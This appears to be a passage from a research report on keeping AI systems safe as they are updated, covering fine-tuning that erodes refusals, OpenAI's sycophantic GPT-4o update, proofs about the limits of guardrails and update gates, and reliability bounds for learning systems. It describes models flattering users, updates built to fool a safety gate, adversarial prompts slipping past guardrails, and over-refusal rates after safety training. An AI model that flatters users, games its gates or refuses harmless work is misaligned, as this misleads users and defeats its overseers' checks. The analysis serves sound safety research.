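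When an update changes a model's weights, the loss of safety resembles the catastrophic forgetting of other skills. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) studied this loss during fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. They treated safe behaviour as the first task a model learns and the customer's task as the second, then tried six established methods for retaining a first task.

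They first taught Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, using 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned it on mathematics problems, film reviews or computer code. These are the attack success rates afterwards, in per cent:

| Method | How it works | Maths | Reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Trains on the new data alone | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
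| EWC | Penalises changes to weights that mattered for safety | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 |
| MagMax | Merges the weight changes from both tasks | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 |
| LwF | Keeps the model's internal states close to the safe model's | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| A-GEM | Corrects weight changes that conflict with safety examples | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Refresh Learning | Replays safety examples, with a brief unlearning step | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
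| DER | Replays safety examples and copies the safe model's scores | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Refresh Learning had the lowest rates, but its accuracy on film reviews was 87.3%, compared with 95.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues therefore prefer Dark Experience Replay (DER), which lost little accuracy anywhere.

DER starts before the update. The developer picks a small set of harmful requests with suitable refusals, 250 of them for the maths task. The safe model processes each one, and the developer stores its logits, the raw scores that it gives to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During fine-tuning, the model trains on batches of customer data and on samples from this store. For the customer data, the training measures how badly the model predicts the right answers. For the stored examples, it measures how far the model's current logits have moved from the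 saved ones. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of both errors:

L(θ) = E[CE(f_θ(x), y)] + λ · E[‖f_θ(x′) − z‖²]

Here θ is the model's weights and f_θ is its logits. CE is the prediction error on a customer example x with correct answer y, x′ is a stored example, and z is its saved logits. λ sets how much the old behaviour counts. Saved logits hold more information than the refusal text because they record the probability the safe model gave to every alternative.

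DER also worked when customers slipped harmful examples into their data. When these made up 30% of the maths data, attack success was 84.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.8% with DER. LwF, which stores no safety examples, worked well with 10% harmful data, but attack success reached 59.9% at 30%. DER's main drawback was over-refusal. With 10% harmful data, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

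A less obvious drawback of the formula's second term is that it rewards the model for staying as it was, whether or not it was safe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested this by fine-tuning the released versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on programming, German summaries and science questions, one after another, in all six possible orders. Safety declined in every order. Average attack success rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. Over three of the orders, DER held Mistral's rate at 46.7%, so it prevented the decline as intended but also preserved most of the flaws Mistral already had.

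Training directly on the refusal text lowered Mistral's rate to 1.0%. But the model then refused 66.4% of harmless requests on a difficult benchmark, compared with 13.0% originally and 18.1% with DER. Scores on the three tasks hardly differed between methods, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have noticed neither problem.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also found that the order of updates matters. The same three tasks in different orders left Llama with attack success rates between 19.6% and 52.1%. A developer therefore could not predict the effect of several updates in sequence by testing each one separately on the original model.

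The word "forgetting" may also mislead. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models. All the training data were harmless, yet 84 of the versions complied with at least ten percentage points more of the harmful requests than before. For each original model, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the probe unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

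The probe still worked as well as before at the end of the user's request in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last point before the answer begins, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in versions that refused less, compared with 87% in the others. The models still encoded that a request was harmful, but this no longer reliably led to a refusal. A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it, and this one was less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources. Even so, a monitor built on the original model might keep working after an update that has weakened the model's refusals.

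Cao and colleagues contradict Alssum and colleagues on the effect of mathematics problems. Training on them had badly damaged Llama 2, but it weakened refusals in only one of Cao and colleagues' eight models. Differences in the length of training, or in how thoroughly each model had already learned to refuse, might explain this. Chance also plays a part, since repeating the same training with a different random seed changed harmful compliance by up to 26 points. A developer therefore can't judge an update's safety from the training data alone, or assume that a good result from one training run will be repeated in the next.

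Another remedy is to change the safety training that comes before any update. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes safety training that searches for weights whose safety score stays high when later training changes the model. Mistral and Qwen models trained this way kept more of their safety score when the researchers fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions.

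### The sycophantic GPT-4o

The best-documented failure of an update in a widely used product happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. Although OpenAI made the update and the model did not change itself, the model learned partly from its users' reactions.

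OpenAI updates the model partly through reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score its answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new ratings probably amplified the sycophancy.

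Before release, automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

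The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from the same week, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI found and fixed the problem quickly and still had the old weights, but restoring them could not undo anything people had already done on the model's advice.

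OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk. Its guidelines for its models discouraged it, and staff had discussed it for some time, but they had not foreseen that several changes that seemed good would combine to produce it. Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and committed to letting misgivings about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. The second change is more useful against failures that nobody has identified. The testers weren't checking for anything in particular, which made their unease vague but also let them notice a problem that no test covered.

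### How far the findings carry over

Several teams, using different models, memories and training data, have found that learning from harmless material can make a system less safe. The size of the effect in current products is much less certain. The fine-tuning studies used models with between 2 and 32 billion weights. The experiments with agents included much larger models, but the newest commercial models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 and have since had successors. Size alone does not seem to prevent the problem, given how much the 480-billion-weight programming agent changed, but a larger size may reduce it. When Cao and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, compliance rose by 20 to 31 points in the versions of Qwen3-8B whose refusals weakened, and by 11 to 20 points in those of Qwen3-32B.

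The results may overstate the danger, because the experimental agents also lacked protections that a careful company would add. They generally saved their lessons without review, and nobody was there to reject a bad update. On the other hand, an agent in daily use could pass 800 tasks within months, and few researchers have followed one beyond that number. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether a repair lasts once the agent resumes learning.

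Attack success rates are more relevant to some uses than others. A public chatbot will certainly get requests for malicious code, but nobody at the engineering firm asks the office agent for any. A fall in that agent's refusal rate would therefore matter less than a habit of approving whatever had gone smoothly before. Shao and colleagues' refund cases are closer to that kind of failure, but they are among the least extensive of the experiments. A lower refusal rate is also not always bad, since most users would welcome fewer refusals of harmless requests. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B refused 72.4% of the harmless requests on Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's harder benchmark, and after ordinary fine-tuning in three of the orders it refused 11.1%.

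Few of these failures were strictly unforeseen. As Alssum and colleagues acknowledge, researchers had reported by 2023 that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a developer who meets the problem now faces a known risk. Any sensible list of risks would also have included the outcomes, such as harmful code and money given away for no good reason. The causes were more surprising. A single refund changed one agent's policy, and a procedure for choosing among three drafts turned out to favour malware.

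This is partly a result of the method. A benchmark tests only for harms that somebody has already written down, so it can reveal a new way of causing one of them but not a new kind of harm. To find a new kind, somebody has to read what the agent did, as Shao and colleagues did when they found the refund in the logs.

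## Do logic and computability rule out a complete guarantee?

Unlike a benchmark, which covers only the cases somebody has written down, a proof can cover every case at once. A complete guarantee would therefore seem to need a checker that reads the code of a system and each of its updates, and works out whether the system will ever do harm. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no checker can do this for every program. This does not prove that nobody can guarantee the safety of a capable AI system that keeps changing, although some researchers now infer that it does.

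### Rice's theorem

Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. This is known as the halting problem. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of whatever it predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, extends this to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether a script contains the word "pay", which anyone can check by searching for it.

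The proof can be shown with the property "never performs a forbidden action", where the forbidden action is a payment without approval. If a checker could decide this property for every program, it could also decide whether any program M finishes on any input w. We would write a new program p that runs M on w without paying anybody and then, if M finishes, makes an unapproved payment. Since p is safe exactly when M runs forever, the checker's verdict on p would show whether M finishes. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For a different property, p would imitate a program with different behaviour after M finishes, instead of making a payment.

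Such a program can be short and easy to read. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if one is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled. In a test of a million steps, the program checked every even number up to 2,000,004 and never performed the forbidden action. A similar program for the false conjecture that every square is below one million performed it at step 1,001.

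If a program is forbidden to make a certain payment, watching it can confirm any violation but can never confirm compliance, because the program might make the payment next. Pérez-Acle shows that for some other requirements, observation can confirm neither. One example is the requirement that every customer eventually get an answer. A customer who is still waiting may get an answer tomorrow, and the answers given so far don't prove that the next customer will get one.

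### Guardrails and adversarial prompts

Many developers protect a language model with guardrails, which are rules and filters that block unacceptable requests. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Apostol Vassilev (2026) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt (an input written to get around them). His argument builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which proved that any consistent, finitely stated system of mathematics that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of the shortest program that can produce a given text.

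The main theorem assumes an idealised AI system that accepts prompts of any length, and a policy that classes some prompts as unacceptable. There are infinitely many of these, because anyone can lengthen an unacceptable prompt by putting a harmless remark about the weather in front of it. A checker accepts a statement only if it is true and has a proof that the checker can verify. The proof then runs as follows:

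1. Choose a number n. For each unacceptable prompt x, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
3. Write a program that goes through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, in order of length, until it finds a proof of the statement for some x. It then outputs that x.
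4. The only part of this program that depends on n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. If the program ever stopped, it would have output an x that, according to the proof it had just found, no program so short can output. It therefore never stops, and none of the true statements has a proof.

Vassilev's proof doesn't support the paper's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statements are about the length of the shortest program that could generate a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without this information. Suppose the policy is to block every prompt that contains the word "bomb". All the proof's assumptions hold and the same statements are unprovable, yet a simple word search enforces the policy perfectly. The program in step 3 of the proof must itself be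 able to list the unacceptable prompts.

A second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. In one of the two cases in its proof, the statement about x is false and therefore can't be proved. With a limit on length, a complete list of unacceptable prompts exists in principle, but Vassilev points out that nobody has the resources to test every prompt within the limit.

The conclusion is still plausible for other reasons. Language is ambiguous, and Vassilev gives the example of a request to show how people break bank encryption, which could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Rice's theorem also supports a weaker version of the conclusion. If an agent will run any program that a prompt contains, no finite set of guardrails that always reaches a decision can block every prompt that leads to a forbidden action and let all the others through. Guardrails that block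 all code could still stop every such attack, but they would also stop a lot of useful work.

A June 2026 NIST news article about the proof concludes that developers should give up the idea of securing a system once. It recommends that they employ red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), keep updating the guardrails against the prompts these teams discover, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. This approach adds a deliberate search for failures to find-and-fix, and it seems sensible whether or not the proof supports it.

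The theorem still applies if a team updates its guardrails by adding a rule for every adversarial prompt it finds, because the set of rules remains finite and the theorem covers all finite sets. Vassilev compares this to adding axioms to mathematics in response to Gödel, after which "you're back to where you started".

Pérez-Acle gives a more rigorous proof that a gap moves in this way, although his gap consists of safe programs that the rules fail to approve. In his model, a gatekeeper uses a rulebook to approve programs, and each approval needs a certificate, which is evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The rulebook is sound if it never approves an unsafe program. For any sound rulebook, somebody can write a program q that searches for a certificate approving q itself and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, q would misbehave and the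 rulebook would be unsound. So no certificate exists, and q is safe because it searches forever, but the rulebook does not approve it.

The gatekeeper could now add q to the approved list. The longer rulebook would still be sound, because q searches only the old one, but somebody could write a new safe program that searches the longer rulebook, and that program would be missing from it. Every sound rulebook leaves out infinitely many safe programs. If the part of the rulebook that checks certificates is n bits long, q needs only about n bits plus a constant. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple checkers, and each version was roughly 940 characters longer than its checker.

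### Systems that change themselves

A gate is a check that accepts or rejects each proposed update before it takes effect. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether an automatic gate could accept every update that improves a system and reject all others. They treat the current and proposed systems as programs and score each by its behaviour. The score can measure almost anything, including safety. Their proof requires only that it can take two values, one better than the other.

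Suppose the current system has the worse score. The proposed program runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. So the gate either accepts an update that is no improvement or rejects one that is. A computer has checked this proof and two of the others in the paper.

Several ways around the problem fail. A gate that makes random choices can't keep its chance of error below a third for every possible update. Requiring the gate only to find one improvement in a list of proposals doesn't help, because a proposal can depend on which one the gate selects. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to write a program that defeats it, but such a program still exists. Moser and colleagues note that, in practice, a system can gradually learn to predict the gate by observing which of its updates the gate accepts. This matters more for a continuously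 learning system, which gets far more chances to learn than one that a developer updates twice a year.

A time limit removes the contradiction. Suppose the gate considers a fixed number of proposed programs and judges each only by what it does within a fixed number of steps. The gate can then run them all and compare their scores. A program that ran the gate inside itself would reach the time limit before it could use the verdict. The gate's answers are now exact, but only for behaviour within the limit.

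Moser and colleagues show how this can go wrong without any trickery. A system might solve ten tasks correctly but take slightly longer on each than the gate allows, so its measured score is 0. Each update then makes the system fast enough on one task for it to count, but makes it fail another that was too slow to count. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the system actually solves has fallen from ten to five. Every update met the gate's standard. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

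In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) considers whether a system stays safe when it modifies itself. Let Φ be the rule that turns each version x into the next version, Φ(x). An update preserves safety status if x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. If the behaviour of Φ(x) depends only on the behaviour of x, then whether the update preserves safety status also depends only on the behaviour of x. Rice's theorem then implies that no procedure can decide in every case whether an update preserves safety status, provided that it does so for some programs and not for others.

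The paper then infers that even somebody who knew the current version was safe could not work out whether the next one would be. That doesn't follow. In the paper's own example, a system counts as safe if it answers every input, and the update deletes every answer except the one for input 0. The update makes any safe system unsafe, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe can predict that the next one won't be. The only difficulty is finding out whether the current version is safe.

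The inference holds for some other update rules. Suppose the current version only prints a program M and an input w, and the update replaces it with the program p from the proof of Rice's theorem, which makes a payment if M finishes on w. Every such current version is harmless, but predicting whether the next one is safe requires solving the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita's further conclusion, that nobody can certify a system's lasting safety until its behaviour has stopped changing, is too strong. If the office agent may update only the greeting in its letters, it could invent a new greeting every day forever, and a short proof would still show that it never pays an invoice. Gumbau Mezquita recognises that restricting the permitted updates takes a system outside the theorem, but treats this as giving up some of the system's generality. That is a fair description, though the loss may be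 acceptable for an office agent.

The same paper argues that having one AI supervise another does not help, because the supervisor would need a supervisor too. The theorem behind this argument assumes that every supervisor also keeps modifying itself, but a developer can prevent that by freezing the supervisor. A further theorem shows that a system can pass a finite set of tests at every stage and misbehave on every other input. This is a serious objection to relying on tests, but it applies only to checkers that observe behaviour. A checker that reads the code might detect that the program treats the test cases differently.

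### What the theorems leave open

All these results are about checkers that must handle every program and never make a mistake. They do not show that any particular system is unsafe, or that nobody can prove it safe. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably, but a system that is unpredictable in some respects can be entirely predictable in others, like the agent with the changing greetings.

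One way to escape the theorems is to let the checker reject some safe programs. A checker that rejects everything is sound, although useless. Pérez-Acle sets out what a more useful one needs. Let P be the set of all safe programs, O the programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and A the programs that it does admit. It meets its obligations and admits nothing unsafe if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

which means that A contains everything in O and nothing outside P. If the gatekeeper must always reach a decision, such a checker exists exactly when some set A between O and P has a procedure that can decide membership. The engineering firm could, for example, admit only scripts that contain no payment command and can't call other programs. That would be enough if the scripts it needs only sort mail and book rooms. Some verifiers already in use accept only programs that they can prove safe.

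How restrictive such caution is depends on the programs. Among all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in one simple programming language, Pérez-Acle's cautious methods settled the safety of 98.2% and never made a mistake. In another experiment, a cruder rule rejected any system that contained a forbidden action, even one that could never occur. It accepted 71.9% of the safe systems with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A learning system will lose some good updates in the same way. According to Moser and colleagues, a gate that requires a proof of improvement must miss infinitely many improvements.

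Another way is to restrict the systems. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) stress that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, and recommend building AI systems from components and operations that developers have already proved safe. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations for each input, so it always finishes. If its input has L bits, somebody could in principle check all 2^L inputs. But a message of 100 characters at eight bits each has more than 10^240 possible values, too many to check in practice.

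Melo and colleagues therefore propose a filter in which a judge function checks each output before release and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. If the judge function is correct and always finishes, the filtered system never releases an unacceptable output, whatever network it contains. But an agent that runs a network repeatedly might never finish, so they would also limit the number of steps.

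Gumbau Mezquita objects that even if every system is finite, no procedure can certify a property across all possible finite systems. This is true, but the engineering firm has only one agent at a time, so it needs a new check after each update, not a single verdict on all possible agents. A stronger objection is that each check may take too long. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about what programs do within a time limit will, for some programs, take about as long as running the program for the whole limit. A program with m bits of memory may pass through 2^m states before it repeats itself, so a question can have an answer in theory that nobody will ever be able to compute.

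These are worst cases, and ordinary programs may be much easier to check. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. A test of eight steps missed none of the unsafe programs with four instructions, but it missed 30.2% of those with 24. A test of 128 steps missed none at any length. Random programs of this size are a poor guide to AI agents, but the results suggest that the hard cases are mostly programs designed to defeat the checker. An update that a system has optimised to pass its gate may resemble those programs more than random ones.

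The theorems require exact answers, so they don't cover a gate that is allowed a small chance of error, but *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) derives separate statistical limits for such gates. As Moser and colleagues point out, the theorems also don't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person may not always give the same answer or finish. But a person doesn't necessarily do better, since the office manager can't tell whether the Goldbach program is safe either.

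### Properties that nobody has stated

These theorems all start from a property that someone has already specified. Pérez-Acle describes the forbidden operation as a specified event, "not a model of harm". Melo and colleagues assume that the judge function exists and say that defining it is the main practical difficulty. An unknown unknown is a hazard that nobody has identified, so there may be no property for a checker to test.

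Suppose the engineering firm had a device that could correctly answer any question about the agent's behaviour, including questions that Rice's theorem puts beyond any real checker. The staff would still have to know what to ask. If they had asked whether the agent would ever pay a changed invoice without approval, the device would have exposed the rule that led to the April payment. But if they had asked only whether the agent would ever pay an unknown supplier, the device would have correctly answered no, and the cleaning company would still have received three times the usual amount.

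The April failure involved no difficult computation. Anyone who thought to ask the right question could answer it by reading one sentence in the agent's notes. With the Goldbach program, by contrast, everyone knows exactly which action to worry about, but nobody knows whether it will happen. That makes it a known unknown, even though no existing checker can determine the answer.

A property that names a harmful outcome can still catch causes that nobody imagined, but this depends heavily on its wording. "No money leaves the firm without a person's approval" sounds almost the same as "the accounting program makes no payment without approval", but the second covers only payments made by the accounting program. A perfect checker given the second property would correctly approve the tool that spends money through a web shop.

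## How much risk remains if every flaw is fixed when it is found?

When nobody can prove that a system is safe, its developers can still rely on finding and fixing its flaws. Residual risk is the risk that remains after they have fixed every flaw they know about. For ordinary software, which changes only when engineers change it, this risk has a simple upper limit that keeps falling as long as people use the software. If a system keeps learning, the limit may stop falling.

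### A bound for a fixed number of flaws

Suppose a program starts with N flaws. One of them causes failures at random, on average r times per hour of use, until engineers remove it, which they do the first time it causes a failure. The chance that it has caused none in t hours, and so is still present, is exp(−rt). The failure rate to expect from this flaw after t hours is therefore

r · exp(−rt)

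Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, showed that this product has the same maximum whatever the flaw. A flaw with a high rate has probably shown itself already, and one with a very low rate adds little even if it is still there. The worst rate lies in between. The derivative of the product with respect to r is (1 − rt) · exp(−rt), which is zero when r = 1/t, so the product is never more than 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. For all N flaws together,

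expected failure rate after t hours ≤ N/(et)

Suppose a program starts with 100 flaws, and each is fixed when it first causes a failure. After 10,000 hours of use, a flaw that causes a failure every 100 hours has almost certainly been fixed. One that causes a failure every million hours is very probably still there, but adds only 0.000001 failures an hour. The worst kind causes a failure about once in 10,000 hours and, allowing for the chance that it has already been fixed, adds 0.000037 failures an hour on average. So the 100 flaws together cause at most about 0.0037 failures an hour on average, or one every 272 hours.

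To use this bound, one has to estimate how many flaws there are, but not measure the failure rate of any of them. The bound falls slowly, because halving it takes twice as much use. Lowering it to one failure per billion hours would take about 37 billion hours of use. A million copies that ran day and night and shared every fix would get there in a little over four years, but a single office agent would need 4.2 million years.

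The bound is usually pessimistic, because the program reaches it only if all its flaws have the worst possible failure rate at the same moment. If the rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the bound is about four times too high. Bishop and Bloomfield argued in a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (2003), that the logarithms of the rates tend to follow a bell curve. For complex software, this assumption lowers the bound by a factor of two or three.

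The 1996 paper also compared the bound with real failure records. In an experiment with three programs that contained 31 distinct faults, most of the times between failures were longer than the predicted minimum. Only one fell far short, because of a faulty correction. Records from a telephone exchange followed the prediction less closely. Reliability sometimes dropped after long use, apparently because newly installed exchanges used the software in new ways.

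In these comparisons, Bishop and Bloomfield based N on the number of faults already found, sometimes increasing it by half. Nobody knows how to count the flaws in a neural network, and there might be too many for a finite N to be useful. Bishop and Bloomfield point out that in the extreme case of infinitely many flaws, each with an infinitely small failure rate, testing and correction would leave the overall failure rate unchanged.

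### Which assumptions learning breaks

The argument for the bound assumes that every fix works without disturbing anything else, that no new flaws appear, and that the pattern of use is stable, so that each r stays the same. It also assumes that somebody notices every failure and corrects the flaw at once, and that everyone concerned survives the failure.

Ordinary software breaks some of these assumptions too, and Bishop and Bloomfield found that the effect on the bound is often temporary. If engineers need to see d failures to diagnose a flaw, the bound rises to Nd/(et), which still falls with time. If a faulty correction at time c replaces one flaw with another, the new flaw adds at most 1/(e(t − c)), which is almost the same as 1/(et) long after the correction. The same reasoning applies to the extra flaws from an occasional upgrade.

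A change in how people use the software can be more serious, at least at first. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) gives the example of a program with two branches of equal length. Testers send 99% of the tests down one branch, but users then split evenly between the two. The bound immediately rises by a factor of 17, because half of the use now goes through code that only 1% of the tests reached. The office agent would be in a similar position if it spent its first year booking rooms and then took over the invoices.

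Failure rates drift even when the developer does not change a model's weights. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. The median variation in a category's rate was larger while a single model was in service than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. Learning can also change r directly. If the office agent writes a script for matching invoices and then uses it every time, a mistake that used to affect one invoice in a hundred may affect all of them.

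The remaining assumptions are just as doubtful. Users may not report a failure they enjoy, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, and correcting an AI system may not remove the cause of the failure. If a failure is irreversible, fixing the flaw afterward cannot undo the harm.

The greatest difficulty is the assumption that the stock of flaws is fixed. Bishop and Bloomfield could disregard a few extra flaws because each one matters less as time passes. Cursor can update its programming model every five hours, so the newest flaws in such a system may always be only a few hours old.

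### The floor set by new flaws

The following derivation is this report's own. It keeps the other assumptions of the model and lets updates add flaws at an average rate of v per hour. Each new flaw causes failures at rate r, and engineers remove it at its first failure. Write m(t) for the expected number of these added flaws present after t hours. Updates raise m at rate v and fixes lower it at rate r·m, so

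dm/dt = v − r·m

If there are none at the start, the solution is m(t) = (v/r)(1 − exp(−rt)). Multiplying by r gives the expected failure rate from the added flaws:

v(1 − exp(−rt))

As t grows, this tends to v rather than zero. The limit does not depend on r, because each flaw causes exactly one failure before engineers remove it. In the long run, failures therefore happen as often as updates add flaws. Including failures from the original flaws, the total expected failure rate is at most N/(et) + v.

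Suppose, for illustration, that the system updates every five hours and one update in 100 adds a flaw. Then v is one flaw per 500 hours, and the system will eventually have about 17.5 failures a year for as long as it keeps learning at this pace. If it started with 100 flaws, the bound on the rate of failures they cause drops below 17.5 a year after about 18,400 hours, a little over two years. From then on, even if every flaw is fixed perfectly when it is found, most of the fixes will be for flaws that updates added.

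A system can have almost no failures in its first year and still contain many flaws. Updates add 17.5 flaws on average in that year. If each flaw causes a failure every 100 hours, engineers find nearly all of them by the end of the year, and the failure rate is close to its long-run level. If each causes a failure only once in a million hours, about 17.4 remain, but the failure rate is less than 1% of its long-run level, so the engineers would see an almost perfect record. The number of unfound flaws would eventually reach v/r, which is 2,000 in this case, and a change in how people use the system might activate many of them at once.

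If many copies share one model and receive every fix immediately, the floor applies to all of them together rather than to each one separately, so 10,000 firms would have 17.5 failures a year between them. But if each fix takes D hours to arrive, the floor for k copies rises to v(1 + krD), because the flaw keeps causing failures in every copy until then. Sharing a model also doesn't help if each company's agent learns separately from its own staff, because each agent will then have its own flaws and its own floor.

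Several things can lower the floor. If the system learns less as it matures, v may fall towards zero, and the failure rate will fall with it. Open-endedness means that new behaviour keeps appearing, but it does not determine how often that behaviour is flawed. A gate that rejects half of the flawed updates halves v. Later updates may also erase some flaws by chance before those flaws cause any failure. If each flaw is erased at rate u, the floor is v·r/(r + u). Faulty repairs raise the floor. If each repair adds q new flaws on average, the floor rises to v/(1 − q) when q is less than 1, and the failure rate never settles when q is 1 or more.

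New flaws also undermine a more optimistic argument from aviation. *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* (Bishop, 2013) proposes counting the failures over a whole fleet's lifetime instead of the failure rate at any moment. If operators ground the fleet during each repair and each attempted fix succeeds with probability p, a flaw causes at most 1/p failures on average. N flaws therefore cause at most N/p failures on average, however long the fleet flies.

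In Bishop's example, the software has one dangerous flaw, a fix succeeds 10% of the time, and one failure in 1,000 leads to an accident. The fleet can then expect ten failures and 0.01 accidents in its lifetime. If it keeps flying during repairs that take three months, it can expect 21 failures. Averaged over five years, that comes to 1.3 accidents per billion hours, compared with 100 per billion without fixes. Bishop acknowledges that the earliest passengers might face a greater risk than this average, and that regulators did not accept such arguments at the time.

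If the software kept learning, the number of flaws, N, would no longer be constant. With the same figures and a grounded fleet, each new flaw would add ten failures and 0.01 expected accidents, so the expected total would reach one accident by the hundredth flaw.

### What a clean test record shows

A developer might prefer to test each version until it is clearly safe enough. If a system fails in a fraction p of trials, it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. When p = 3/n, this is about exp(−3), or 5%. So after n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the agent correctly handles all 3,000 of the engineering firm's realistic test invoices, its failure rate is probably below one in 1,000.

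The 95% means that a system with a higher failure rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. It does not mean this particular agent has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on what we knew about the agent beforehand. The trials must also resemble real use, since testing the agent on three thousand copies of the same easy invoice would show very little.

Strictly speaking, the result applies only to the version tested. If the office agent processes 100 invoices between updates without a failure, that shows only that the current version's failure rate is below 3%. The developer can argue that the earlier evidence remains valid after a small update, but then the guarantee depends on that argument as well as the tests.

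Testing becomes infeasible when the required failure rate is low enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a typical flight-control requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours. At that rate, a single copy on test would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

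Fixing flaws during the tests does not save enough time. Butler and Finelli took the failure rates of an experimental program as its first few bugs were removed and extended the trend. If the trend held, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Extending a trend that far from six points is hardly reliable, but Butler and Finelli were following the method's own assumptions.

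Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what somebody should believe after a long period without failure. For an observer with no other knowledge of the system, they calculated that after t hours of failure-free operation, the chance of another s hours without failure is

t/(t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of running for a thousand more, and an even chance of a billion hours without failure requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. Someone who starts with good evidence from elsewhere can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence then comes from that evidence.

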